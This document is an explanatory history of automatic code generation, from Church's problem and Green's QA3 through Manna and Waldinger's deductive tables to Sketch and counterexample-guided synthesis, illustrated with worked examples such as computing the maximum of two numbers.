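# How code generation moved from program synthesis to autonomous coding agents

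## What generating a program means and how the result is judged

Code generation is the automatic production of computer programs from a description of what they should do. Researchers call that description a specification, and it can be a logical formula, a set of examples, a suite of tests or a paragraph of English. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who argued in 1945 that computers could do the mechanical parts of programming themselves. The logician Alonzo Church posed a version of the problem for circuits in 1957, and by 1969 theorem provers were producing correct programs a few lines long. In 2026, AI systems build large programs with no human help along the way.

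### Compiling and generating

A compiler also turns one description of a computation into another, and its inventors saw it as automatic programming. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, hoped that IBM's 704 computer would "code problems for itself" as well as human coders did, and without their errors. In one job they describe, a programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first output was wrong because one of the programmer's statements contained a mistake, which the compiler had translated faithfully.

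A year later, Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, presented FORTRAN under that name. By the time Rich and Waters (1992) wrote *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, nobody would have used the phrase for a compiler, though Rich and Waters thought it was fair for the 1950s, when the alternative was machine code. Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Programming*, now apply it to code written by AI models.

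*Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) distinguishes synthesizers from compilers by their use of search. A compiler translates a fully specified program by rule, whereas a synthesizer searches many possible programs for one that fits the specification. Solar-Lezama makes the same distinction but admits that it is blurry, since some research compilers also search for the fastest way to carry out a computation.

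FORTRAN, for example, had a built-in function, MAXF, that returned the largest of its arguments. A programmer who wrote MAXF(X, Y) got working instructions because someone had already worked out how to find a maximum. A synthesizer receives only a definition of a maximum and has to find the method.

Lyu and colleagues use "program synthesis" as a synonym for code generation. The term's classical meaning is narrower and requires a guarantee that the finished program meets its specification.

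### Ways of specifying a program

The maximum of two numbers is a standard teaching example in the field. *Language to Specify Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2014) uses it to introduce a notation for synthesis tasks. Write f(x, y) for the program's result on two integers x and y. The specification has three conditions, which must hold for every pair:

- f(x, y) ≥ x
- f(x, y) ≥ y
- f(x, y) = x or f(x, y) = y

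One program that meets these conditions is "if x ≥ y then return x, otherwise return y". None of the conditions specifies this procedure, but all of them are needed. Without the last one, x² + y² would also qualify, since for integers it is never smaller than x or y. If only the last condition applied, a program that always returned x would qualify.

The same task looks different in each of the usual forms of specification.

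| Form | The maximum, specified this way | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logical formula | The three conditions, for all integers | How fast or readable the program should be |
| Input-output examples | f(3, 5) = 5 and f(7, 2) = 7 | Every other pair of numbers |
| Tests | Run the program on 1,000 random pairs and check the three conditions each time | Every pair outside the sample |
| Ordinary language | "Return the bigger number" | What to do with equal numbers, or with a missing one |

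Formulas work less well for a slightly larger program than they do for the maximum. Rich and Waters specified one such program in several forms. It reads a string of characters as an octal (base-8) number and returns its value, or −1 if the string contains no such number. Their two-sentence English version doesn't specify whether a sign may precede the number or what happens if the number is too big for the machine. Their six examples, such as "132" giving 90, leave the reader to guess that the numbers are in base 8, and don't show how to handle letters or leading zeros. Their logical version defines exactly which strings count, but it takes several lines of dense quantifiers, and they concede that it is far from obvious that those lines define the octal value.

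Examples are a weak way to specify a program because too many programs fit them. Gulwani and colleagues describe a spreadsheet tool that is shown "John Smith" turned into "Smith, J." as its only example. The tool's language may contain millions of programs that fit, and most of them would fail on the next name. A request in ordinary language can have two reasonable readings. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one 2 or drop both. A human programmer would know from context or ask, but a language model, the kind of AI system behind current coding tools, tends to choose based on patterns in its training data.

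Translating English into a formula shifts this problem to the translation. Lahiri describes a formal specification that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote for finding the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it, because it did not require the result to include *all* the common elements. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that a formula based on a misread sentence may reject correct code or accept faulty code. Automatic measures can catch some of these errors, but Lahiri concludes that only the user can finally judge whether a specification is right.

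Rich and Waters went further and called the complete requirement a myth. A cash machine withdrawal is easy to describe in outline, but a complete description would have to list every screen, every precaution against fraud inside the bank, and every failure of the telephone line and what should happen after each. They compared a requirement to a contract, which works only when both parties act in good faith, and concluded that an automatic programmer would have to make sensible assumptions about whatever the user left out. Gulwani and colleagues add that users often do not know everything they want until they see a first attempt. Both points apply to a one-line request to a modern AI system at least as well as they did to earlier systems.

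### Generator and checker

Most code-generating systems combine a generator that proposes programs with a checker that accepts or rejects them. Some checkers give only a yes or a no. Others return a counterexample, an input on which the proposed program breaks the specification, and the generator can use it to make a better proposal.

To find a program that returns the maximum of x and y, the generator might start with the shortest program it has, "return x". The checker finds that for x = 0 and y = 1 the result is smaller than y. The generator then tries "return y", which works for that pair but fails for x = 1 and y = 0. "Return 1" is correct for both pairs but wrong for almost all others, so the checker produces a third pair, such as x = 5 and y = 2. Each counterexample rules out many wrong programs, and eventually the generator has to try one that compares x with y.

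How far an accepted program can be trusted depends on the kind of check it passed. A test checks the program on only one input. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, illustrated this limit with a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing does prove a program correct if there are few enough possible inputs to try every one. A program that returns the larger of two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible inputs, which a computer can try in a moment. For two 32-bit numbers, trying every input at a billion tests per second would take over 580 years.

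Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the program's structure instead of treating it as a black box. To prove that a program returns the maximum of two integers x and y, suppose first that x ≥ y. The program returns x, which is one of the two inputs, is at least as large as itself, and is at least as large as y by assumption. If x < y, the program returns y, and the same argument works with the names exchanged. Every pair of integers falls under one of these cases, so the proof covers infinitely many inputs. Checking the conditions whenever the program runs in actual use gives an intermediate degree of assurance. Lahiri notes that this slows the program down and catches an error only when it occurs.

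A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may not fully capture the intended task. For example, a valid proof could show that a program that always returns the empty list meets GPT-4's conditions for finding common elements.

### Why the search gets hard

The obvious way to generate a program is to try candidates in order of length, but the number of candidates grows very quickly. A language containing only x, y, 0, 1, plus and minus has 4 expressions with no operator. It has 32 with one operator, because there are four choices on the left, four on the right and two operators. There are 512 expressions with two operators, 10,240 with three and about 72 trillion with ten.

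Most of these are equivalent, such as x + y and y + x, and good search methods discard the duplicates. In languages with conditions and loops, far more of the programs differ, and the growth is also exponential. Gulwani and colleagues write that in 2017 a leading system for finding shorter versions of existing code could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs, but that a system would have to explore 10⁵⁹⁴³ to discover an expert's version of MD5, a widely used routine for computing digital fingerprints of files. For a general-purpose programming language and an arbitrary specification, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can solve every instance.

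None of the 72 trillion expressions computes the maximum, because adding and subtracting can produce only linear functions and the maximum is not linear. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019) makes this point with a similar example. Adding "if-then-else" to the language makes it possible to express the maximum, but it also makes the search larger.

Designers of synthesizers therefore choose the language carefully, and often build a domain-specific language, which is a small language restricted to one kind of task. A good choice can make up for a thin specification. In the same lecture notes, Solar-Lezama defines a small language for lists, with sorting, joining, cutting and recursion, and gives one example, in which the input is the numbers 1 to 8 and the output is the same numbers in reverse order. Infinitely many Python programs fit that example, but the shortest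 program in the small language that fits it correctly reverses any list. The small language, though, cannot express most of what people want a computer to do.

### Generators that learn from data

Another way to cope with a huge space of programs is to use machine learning to train the generator to propose likely programs first. Machine learning finds a function that fits a set of data. Solar-Lezama regards it as a special case of program synthesis in which the data are the specification and the family of candidate functions is fixed in advance.

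The neural network is the most important family here. It is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear step and passes the output on. Training runs the network on examples, measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents*, write the task as P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. The model generates a program, like any other text, by repeatedly choosing a token and appending it. The choice is usually partly random, so a second run may produce a different program.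 Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. For each token, a transformer computes how much weight to give each earlier token and combines their information accordingly. When it writes a variable's name on line 200, it can therefore draw directly on the line that introduced the variable.

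Models are usually trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, including public code. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and Lyu and colleagues credit this with letting models absorb so much general knowledge of programming. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen collection, such as task descriptions paired with good solutions. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example solutions. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For code, the score can come from running tests, and in that case the tests, including any faults in them, shape what the model learns to write.

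Next-token prediction includes no check that a program works. Lahiri calls its output "plausible by construction", in contrast to the "correct by construction" output of a classical synthesizer.

### Reliability and scope

Reliability and scope are two measures for comparing such different methods. Reliability is how often the generated code does what the user asked, and how strong the assurance is that it does. Scope is the size and variety of the programs a method can produce.

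Reliability covers both whether a system delivers a program and whether that program is correct, and a system can be strong on one and weak on the other. Early synthesizers built on theorem proving guaranteed that any program they delivered was correct but, as Gulwani and colleagues explain, could not guarantee that the search would finish. A language model nearly always delivers something, for almost any request, but with no guarantee that it is correct. Even a high success rate on tests is not a proof of correctness. Scope has grown more visibly than reliability. Dong and colleagues contrast earlier systems, which completed a line or filled in the body of a function, with coding agents, which take on entire projects. These agents are language models that run commands and react to the results.

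Larger programs also need more reliable components. Dijkstra gave a formula for this, in which a program of N components, each correct with probability p, is correct with a probability of roughly P = pᴺ. If p is 99 per cent, a program of 100 components has about a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and one of 1,000 components has about one chance in 23,000. For a program of 1,000 components to have an even chance, each component would have to be correct about 99.93 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that faults are independent and that nobody repairs a component before building on it. A generator that tests and corrects its own work can do better, to the extent that its tests find the faults.

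## Programs extracted from proofs: QA3 and the method of Manna and Waldinger

The first program synthesizers treated writing a program as proving a theorem. The theorem states that for every permitted input there is an output that meets the specification. A proof that shows how to find that output, and not only that it exists, contains a program for computing it.

### Church's problem

In 1957, Church posed a problem about circuits that run forever. At each tick of a clock, the circuit receives an input bit and emits an output bit. Given a logical requirement that relates the whole input stream to the whole output stream, the task is to find a circuit that meets it for every possible input, or to show that none exists. For example, a circuit with one bit of memory can make each output equal to the previous input, but no circuit can make each output equal to the next input, because that input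 has not yet arrived.

Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber published a solution in 1969. *The Church Synthesis Problem over Continuous Time* (Rabinovich and Fattal, 2024) explains that it covers requirements written in monadic second-order logic, which here describes moments in time and sets of moments. The procedure translates the requirement into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, which reads the input and output streams and accepts exactly the pairs that meet the requirement. It then treats the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses each input bit and the circuit replies with an output bit. The circuit wins if the automaton accepts the resulting pair of streams. If the circuit has a strategy that always wins, the procedure uses that strategy as the circuit's design.

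The procedure always finishes, and it never misses a solvable case by considering only finite automata. Büchi and Landweber proved that if any method of producing the output works, a finite automaton works too (Rabinovich, 2007, *The Church Synthesis Problem with Parameters*).

The drawback is the translation into an automaton, whose complexity is "nonelementary" in the length of the specification, according to *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints* (2024). This means that no fixed stack of exponentials, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, bounds it. The approach was also limited to finite-state systems. *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025) points out that Church had not restricted the problem this way, and that the field narrowed it after Büchi and Landweber's success. A machine with a fixed number of states cannot sort lists of arbitrary length, because it would have to store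 the whole list.

### How QA3 turned a proof into a program

*Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) addressed programs of that kind with QA3, a question-answering system that Green and Robert Yates had programmed at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). QA3 worked in first-order logic, which can express facts about all or some members of any collection. No procedure can settle every question in this logic, so QA3 sometimes reached its time or memory limit and reported that it had found no proof.

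To prove a statement, QA3 assumed its opposite, added the known facts (axioms), and applied a rule called resolution to look for a contradiction. From "A or B" and "not A or C", resolution infers "B or C", because A is either true or false. If the two versions of A contained variables, QA3 first looked for values that made them match.

Green added a marker, the answer literal, which kept track of those values. In one of his examples a robot can push a box from place b to place c, and from c to d. The box starts at b, and the question is whether it can reach d. QA3 starts from the opposite, with the marker attached, and works backwards:

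1. In state s the box is not at d, or s is an answer.
2. In state s the box is not at c, or the state after pushing it from c to d is an answer.
3. In state s the box is not at b, or the state after pushing it from b to c and then from c to d is an answer.

The box is at b in the starting state. That contradicts the first half of line 3, and the second half is the robot's plan.

To get a program, the user asks whether for every x there is a y such that R(x, y), where R is the specification. The negation of this claim is that some input has no suitable output. QA3 gives this input a name and assumes nothing else about it, so the answer it constructs works for any input. The same specification can also be used for three easier jobs, which Green illustrated with the task of sorting two different numbers.

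| Job | Question to QA3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Is (1, 2) the ordered version of (2, 1)? | Yes |
| Simulation | Is there an ordered version of (2, 1)? | Yes, (1, 2) |
| Verifying | Does this program order every pair? | Yes |
| Program writing | Does every pair have an ordered version? | Yes, and here is a program that finds it |

### What QA3 wrote

The program for ordering a pair was in LISP, a language whose programs are functions and whose main data structure is the list. In plainer notation, it reads "if first(x) < second(x) then x, otherwise the pair (second(x), first(x))". QA3 needed six axioms to find it. Four described LISP's conditional and its operations on pairs, one defined an ordered pair, and one stated that LISP's comparison function agrees with the mathematical "less than".

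QA3 produced the if-then-else through a trick in the search. When a step was about to produce a statement with two different answers attached, this meant the program needed a test, so QA3 brought in the axioms for the conditional and combined the two answers into one.

Sorting a list was much harder, and Green gave QA3 a lot of help. He defined a sorted list and what it means for two lists to have the same elements. He supplied a function called merge, which inserts one number into a sorted list, and an axiom stating that merge does this correctly. The question also included the name of the function to be written, its number of arguments and the induction hypothesis that the function correctly sorts the list without its first element. QA3 only had to derive that an empty list is already sorted and that any other list can be sorted by sorting everything after the first element and then merging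 that element in.

At first it couldn't do even that in a reasonable time, although Green found a proof by hand. It succeeded after he replaced the axioms with a shorter set, based on a suggestion by Yates. Green (1969), in *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, his doctoral thesis, prints the proof, which has 26 lines. To find it, QA3 tried 2,403 pairs of statements and generated 286 new ones. Green admitted that he had "tuned" the search strategy somewhat for this problem. The resulting program fits on one line:

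sort(x) = if x is not empty then merge(first(x), sort(rest(x))), otherwise the empty list

### Did the programs have no errors?

Green wrote that "any programs automatically written by this method have no errors". In *PROW*, Waldinger and Lee (1969) described a second program writer, presented at the same conference in May 1969. They wrote that its programs were "free from logical errors" and needed no debugging. PROW also extracted programs from resolution proofs, but its axioms did not include facts about the programming language. A separate component translated the finished proof into LISP, and replacing it gave programs in another language. Green thought this separation very promising, because QA3 kept all its axioms together and could waste effort applying facts about the problem where it needed facts about LISP.

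The sorting formula in Green's thesis requires the output list y to be in order and to have the same elements as the input list x, meaning that any number on one list is also on the other. It doesn't require a number to occur equally often on both lists, so it accepts (1, 2) as the output for (2, 1, 2). Green's English explanation limits the task to lists without repeats, but the formula contains no such limit. His example merge function keeps repeats, but another could drop them and still satisfy every axiom. A sorting program built on that function would lose data despite having a valid proof of correctness.

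The proof that QA3 found assumes even less. It uses only the facts that merge returns a sorted list when given one and adds the right element, without using the definition of a sorted list. Nearly all the sorting therefore happens inside merge, which QA3 assumed to be correct.

Green also noted that a constructed answer could contain undefined expressions, such as the first element of an empty list, and he recommended discarding such answers. Logic treats such an expression as a name for some unknown object, but a computer running the program has to do something when it reaches the expression.

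So the claim of "no errors" holds if the specification expresses what the user wants, the axioms are true of the actual programming language, and the theorem prover has no bugs. This is still a much stronger assurance than testing gives. Current systems that generate code with a machine-checked proof depend on similar conditions.

### The table of Manna and Waldinger

Zohar Manna of Stanford and Richard Waldinger, one of PROW's inventors, developed the method further. In *Towards Automatic Program Synthesis* (1970), they used it to construct recursive programs, which call themselves, and iterative programs, which run loops, on numbers, lists and trees. Their best-known version, published in 1980 as *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, lays out the proof in a table with columns for assertions, goals and outputs.

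An assertion is a statement already known, and a goal is a statement to prove. The output beside a goal is an expression that would be a correct result if the goal were true. The proof is complete when the goal in some row is "true", because the output in that row is then correct unconditionally.

Finding the maximum of two numbers x and y shows how this works. Here z stands for the result still to be found, and u and v stand for any numbers.

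| Row | Assertion | Goal | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | u = u | | | Known |
| B | u ≥ u | | | Known |
| C | u ≥ v or v ≥ u | | | Known |
| 1 | | z ≥ x and z ≥ y and (z = x or z = y) | z | Specification |
| 2 | | z ≥ x and z ≥ y and z = x | z | Half of row 1 |
| 3 | | z ≥ x and z ≥ y and z = y | z | Half of row 1 |
| 4 | | x ≥ x and x ≥ y | x | Rows 2 and A |
| 5 | | x ≥ y | x | Rows 4 and B |
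| 6 | | y ≥ x and y ≥ y | y | Rows 3 and A |
| 7 | | y ≥ x | y | Rows 6 and B |
| 8 | | not (x ≥ y) | y | Rows 7 and C |
| 9 | | true | if x ≥ y then x, otherwise y | Rows 5 and 8 |

Row 1 is the specification. It can be true in two ways, with z equal to x or z equal to y, and rows 2 and 3 cover these separately. To get from row 2 to row 4, the method matches "z = x" with the fact that everything equals itself. The match works only if z is x, so x replaces z throughout the row, including the output column, where this substitution determines the result. Row 5 drops "x ≥ x", which is always true.

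Row 5 means "if x ≥ y, then x is a correct result". Rows 6 and 7 do the same for y and end with "if y ≥ x, then y is a correct result". Rows 5 and 7 cannot be combined yet because their conditions are different formulas. By assertion C, y ≥ x must be true if x ≥ y is false. Row 8 can therefore be "if x ≥ y is false, then y is a correct result".

Rows 5 and 8 now depend on the same condition, one when it is true and the other when it is false. Since one of the two cases must apply, resolution removes the condition from the goal and makes it a test in the output column. In general, if s is correct when P is true and t is correct when P is false, resolution produces the output "if P then s, otherwise t". The method allows this step only if the program can compute P.

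A proof of the same program in Dijkstra's style also has two cases, but they come from the program, which is written first. In the table, the search for a proof produces the cases, and these determine the program's structure. The proof also depends on assertion C. If some pairs of values could not be compared, the proof would stop at row 7, as it should, because such a pair would have no maximum.

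### How induction produces recursion

Resolution alone can only produce programs with a fixed number of steps, so programs that repeat steps require induction. Suppose the task is to write a function f whose result for every input a satisfies some specification. The induction rule adds an assertion to the table that f meets the specification for every input smaller than a. If the proof uses this assertion, a call to f appears in the output column, which makes the program recursive.

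"Smaller" refers to an ordering that the user chooses. The ordering must be well-founded, meaning that no sequence of inputs can keep getting smaller forever, which guarantees that the recursion stops. Without this restriction, QA3 could have assumed that sort works for x itself and answered sort(x) = sort(x), a program that formally satisfies its specification but never finishes.

The 1980 paper applies the rule to whole-number division. Given i ≥ 0 and j > 0, the task is to find a quotient q and a remainder r such that i = q × j + r, with r at least 0 and smaller than j. If i < j, the quotient is 0 and the remainder is i. Otherwise i − j is a smaller input, and by the induction assertion the program already divides it correctly. Adding j back increases the quotient by one and leaves the remainder alone. The program is therefore:

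- quotient(i, j) = if i < j then 0, otherwise quotient(i − j, j) + 1
- remainder(i, j) = if i < j then i, otherwise remainder(i − j, j)

Given 17 and 5, the program subtracts 5 three times, leaving 12, 7 and then 2, and returns a quotient of 3 and a remainder of 2. Green had to write an induction hypothesis by hand for each new function. In Manna and Waldinger's method, the hypothesis follows from the specification, and the user has to supply only the ordering.

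The 1980 paper described no implementation. A person chose which rows to combine and which rule to apply, and in the division example had to see that i − j was the useful smaller input. Researchers later used the framework to derive programs for square roots, several kinds of sorting, and unification, the variable matching that resolution depends on. All of these algorithms are small and have precise mathematical definitions.

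### Why the programs stayed small

Proof search was the most obvious obstacle. Green wrote in his thesis that QA3 "cannot write long or complex programs" and that too many possibly relevant facts would swamp it. He blamed much of its slowness on the computer, which took about 1.5 milliseconds per LISP function call, and he was moving the system to a faster one. But faster hardware helps little when a search branches. If every step offers ten possible inferences, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps deeper in the same time. SRI's *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, an undated proposal, called the performance of the early program writers "unimpressive" next to a human's and partly blamed weak theorem provers.

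Theorem provers have since become far stronger. In *Program Synthesis in Saturation*, Hozzová, Kovács and colleagues (2024) extended Vampire, a leading modern prover, to extract programs from proofs, and *The Vampire Diary* (2025) lists this as a mode that users can turn on with one option. The 2024 method handles only programs without recursion, so induction remains a separate obstacle. Green had found that the user must carefully formulate a suitable induction axiom for each recursive function. A proof by induction often needs a more general statement than the one to be proved, and there are infinitely many candidates.

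The prover also needs axioms about everything that a human programmer takes for granted. Green ran into this with the robot. The prover needed an axiom to infer that pushing one box left the others where they were, and it had to prove this again for every state in the plan. John McCarthy, the inventor of LISP, called this the frame problem. It also arises with ordinary programs, because each time a program changes one variable, the prover must show that the others keep their values. Green avoided it in his sorting example by using "pure" LISP, in which programs never change a variable's value.

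In practical software, the missing knowledge is often about the subject rather than programming. Barstow's *A Perspective on Automatic Programming* (1984) reports what he and his colleagues found when they examined programs that the oil-services company Schlumberger used to interpret borehole measurements. The programs were 50 to 200 pages long. About a quarter of the calculating code carried out the central mathematical model, and the rest handled special situations, such as a result in which water filled more than 100 per cent of the space in the rock. Barstow concluded that designing algorithms, on which most research had concentrated, was not the hard part of programming in this field, so even a perfect version of the deductive table would have left most of the work undone.

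Someone also has to write the specification. Green believed that describing a correct result was often much easier than computing one. This is true of integer square roots, where the specification is a single line (z² ≤ n < (z + 1)²) and the program needs a loop or recursion. For sorting, the definitions are longer than the program QA3 found, and a program could satisfy them while dropping repeated numbers from the list.

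By the 1980s this had become a general criticism of the field. In *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Balzer (1985) argued that an automatic programmer needs a way to acquire a specification and determine that it is the intended one, as well as a way to turn it into code. He had worked on the problem for nearly 15 years and had already asked, in *Imprecise Program Specification* (1975), how a system could make sense of an imprecise description. Rich and Waters joined the criticism in 1988, calling the idea of complete requirements a myth. They also expected deduction to remain limited to small problems because the number of possible inferences grows so quickly.

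The criticism is strongest for software like a bank's, whose requirements depend on what people want and keep changing. It is weaker in fields where the notation is settled and the same kind of problem recurs.

### Useful systems in narrow fields

Two systems of the 1990s showed that deductive synthesis could be useful in such fields. Douglas Smith built KIDS at the Kestrel Institute, a research organisation that Green had helped to found. The user described the problem and chose a general plan for the algorithm, such as dividing the problem into parts and combining their solutions. KIDS then used deduction to work out the remaining details, so the proof search did not have to find the overall design. Kestrel used KIDS to derive programs for scheduling transport, and later built Planware, a system only for schedulers.

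Amphion, from NASA's Ames Research Center, was closer to QA3. A space scientist posed a question about the positions of planets, moons and spacecraft by drawing a diagram. Amphion translated the diagram into a theorem, automatically proved that an answer existed and extracted a FORTRAN program from the proof. The program called subroutines from a library at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so the prover mostly had to find the right calls and connect them, and seldom needed induction. Specialists had written the axioms about the library and the solar system in advance, and the scientists did not have to read or write any logic.

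Barstow's group also built φ₀, a program writer for the narrow field of borehole analysis. It took equations in the notation that analysts already used and solved them by algebra instead of theorem proving. In seconds or minutes, it produced the kind of test program that would take an analyst hours or days to write. Few people used it, mainly because it accepted only equations, and the analysts also needed to express sequences of steps and conditions. Barstow concluded that such a system must either cover a wide enough area or let people mix its code easily with their own. Later synthesizers based on solvers followed the second approach, letting a programmer write most of a program and leave gaps for the machine to fill.

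## Programs found by search from partial descriptions: Sketch and Flash Fill

QA3 and its successors needed a complete logical specification, axioms about every function a program might use, and a proof. Two later systems needed much less. Sketch (2006) takes a programmer's outline of a program and fills in the details. Flash Fill, which Microsoft shipped in Excel 2013, takes one or two examples from a spreadsheet user. Both search a restricted set of programs for one that fits, instead of deriving it from a proof, and the restriction keeps the search short enough to be useful.

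### Programs with holes

*Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) presented Sketch as a language for code that has to run very fast, such as encryption. The programmer writes two versions of each function. The specification is simple and slow but easy to get right. The sketch is a fast version with holes, marked "??", in place of details that are tedious to work out. The Sketch compiler then looks for numbers to fill the holes so that both versions give the same output on every input.

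One of their examples finds the rightmost 0 in a binary word and marks its place with a 1, so that 1010 0111 gives 0000 1000. The obvious program looks at the bits one by one from the right. A well-known trick does it in three machine operations, (not x) and (x + 1). A programmer who remembers the shape of the trick but not the numbers can write:

not (x + ??) and (x + ??)

Sketch fills the holes with 0 and 1. If the specification asks for the rightmost 1 instead, Sketch fills the same holes with −1 and 0.

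Each basic hole stands for a constant, but programmers can combine several into a larger hole, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients. In one example, the specification is x⁴ + 6x³ + 11x² + 6x and the sketch is (x + 1)(x + 2) times an unknown polynomial. Sketch finds that the missing factor is x(x + 3).

An earlier system, StreamBit, also used sketches, but it derived the fast program by rewriting the specification with rules that preserved its meaning. Programmers had to express their ideas as rewrite rules, and only one of StreamBit's creators could write nontrivial sketches that way. Sketch needs no such rules, because it can try any way of filling the holes and use a checker to reject the wrong ones.

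### Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis

Let P(x) be the specification's output on input x, and S(x, c) the sketch's output when the values c fill its holes. The synthesizer must find a c for which P(x) = S(x, c) for every x.

Sketch does this with SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a formula about true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. A program can be turned into such a formula if it is what Solar-Lezama and colleagues call finite, meaning that its inputs have a limited size and it always stops after a limited number of steps. A program that multiplies two matrices of known size is finite, but a program that must search trees of any size is not.

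The difficulty is the condition that c must work for *every* x, which an ordinary SAT solver cannot handle directly. Sketch therefore divides the task between two solvers:

1. Pick one input at random.
2. The generator looks for a c that makes the sketch agree with the specification on all the inputs collected so far. If there is none, the sketch cannot be completed, and Sketch stops.
3. The checker keeps this c fixed and looks for an input on which the sketch and the specification differ. If there is none, the program is finished.
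4. Otherwise, add the new input to the collection and go back to step 2.

In step 2 only c is unknown, and in step 3 only the input is unknown, so each step is an ordinary SAT problem. The loop must end because every round adds a new input and there are finitely many inputs.

This procedure is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). "Inductive" here means generalising from particular cases, unlike the proofs by induction that produced recursion in the deductive method. In principle the loop could go through every possible input, but it usually needs very few. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, this is because a sketch already fixes the program's overall structure, so a few corner cases can determine the rest.

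### The loop at work on the maximum

CEGIS also works without holes if the generator can propose programs that are correct on a given list of inputs. Suppose the task is again to find the maximum of two integers. The generator builds expressions from x, y, 0, 1, addition, subtraction, comparison and if-then-else. It tries small expressions first, and variables before constants.

| Round | Candidate | Counterexample (x, y) | What goes wrong |
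|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | (0, 1) | Returns 0, which is less than y |
| 2 | y | (1, 0) | Returns 0, which is less than x |
| 3 | 1 | (2, 0) | Returns 1, which is less than x |
| 4 | x + y | (1, 1) | Returns 2, which is neither x nor y |
| 5 | if x ≤ y then y, otherwise x | None | |

After (2, 0) is added, no single symbol fits all the inputs, and x + y is the first longer expression that gives the correct results 1, 1 and 2. It is also the only linear function that fits those three inputs, so once (1, 1) rules it out, no expression using only addition and subtraction can fit. The generator then has to try if-then-else.

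The search order matters here. The expression "if x ≤ 1 then 1, otherwise x" is the same size as the correct program and also gives the right result on all four inputs. The generator reaches the correct program first only because it tries variables before constants. If it tried constants first, it would reach the wrong program first, and the checker would need another input, such as (0, 2), to reject it.

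For integers of any size, the checker is usually an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which extends a SAT solver with rules for arithmetic and common data types. It searches for values of x and y for which the candidate program violates one of the three conditions for a maximum. The guarantee comes from the last check, in which the solver proves that no such values exist for the final candidate.

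*Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues, 2013) gives almost the same run, with (0, 0) as the counterexample to the expression 1. The generator went through about 200 expressions but sent only five to the SMT solver, because it first tested each one on the inputs collected so far. It stored only about 80, because it kept just one of any group that gave the same results on those inputs. For example, when (0, 1) is the only input, 0 and x have the same value, so the generator can drop 0 and everything it would have built from it. The next input, (1, 0), gives them different values, so the enumeration has to start again.

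### What Sketch could solve

Solar-Lezama and colleagues tested Sketch on small but tricky routines, and then on a real cipher.

| Task | Rounds of the loop | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Count the 1s in an 8-bit word | 13 | 1.2 seconds |
| Count the 1s in a 16-bit word | 21 | 17 minutes |
| Reverse the bits of a 64-bit word | 59 | 99 seconds |
| Multiply 12-bit numbers by Karatsuba's method | 8 | 53 seconds |
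| One round of the AES cipher | 655 | 79 minutes |

The loop needed only 21 rounds, although a 16-bit word has 65,536 possible values. Across the benchmarks, the number of rounds grew roughly in line with the number of unknown bits in the holes. The program that Sketch found for this task shifts the word by 1, 2, 8 and then 4 places, which works as well as the textbook order of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

The AES cipher, a US government encryption standard, was the most realistic test. Fast versions of AES replace most of the arithmetic with lookups in four large tables. A programmer would normally have to work out the algebra behind the tables and write another program to fill them. The sketch left the tables as a hole of 32,768 bits. The finished code took about 8 per cent longer to run than the hand-tuned version in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and was more than 900 times as fast as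 the specification.

The table also shows how badly the search could scale, with Sketch taking about 850 times longer to find a program that counts the 1s in 16 bits than in 8. In a separate experiment on the 16-bit version, Sketch took nearly 27 minutes without help, but 22 seconds when the sketch fixed the first shift at 1 and made each later shift a multiple of the one before. A programmer's knowledge could thus replace most of the search. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes the purpose of the method as letting the person contribute the strategy while the machine works out the low-level details.

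Faster solvers contributed the rest. Sketch used general-purpose SAT solvers, so it benefited from solver research done for other purposes. On the hardest problems, it ran about ten times faster with ABC, a solver from circuit design, than with MiniSat, its usual solver. The AES run needed ABC for its last ten checks. SMT solvers improved in the same period, and by 2013 they could handle formulas with thousands of variables. Alur and colleagues attributed this progress to better algorithms, careful tuning, a standard file format and a yearly competition.

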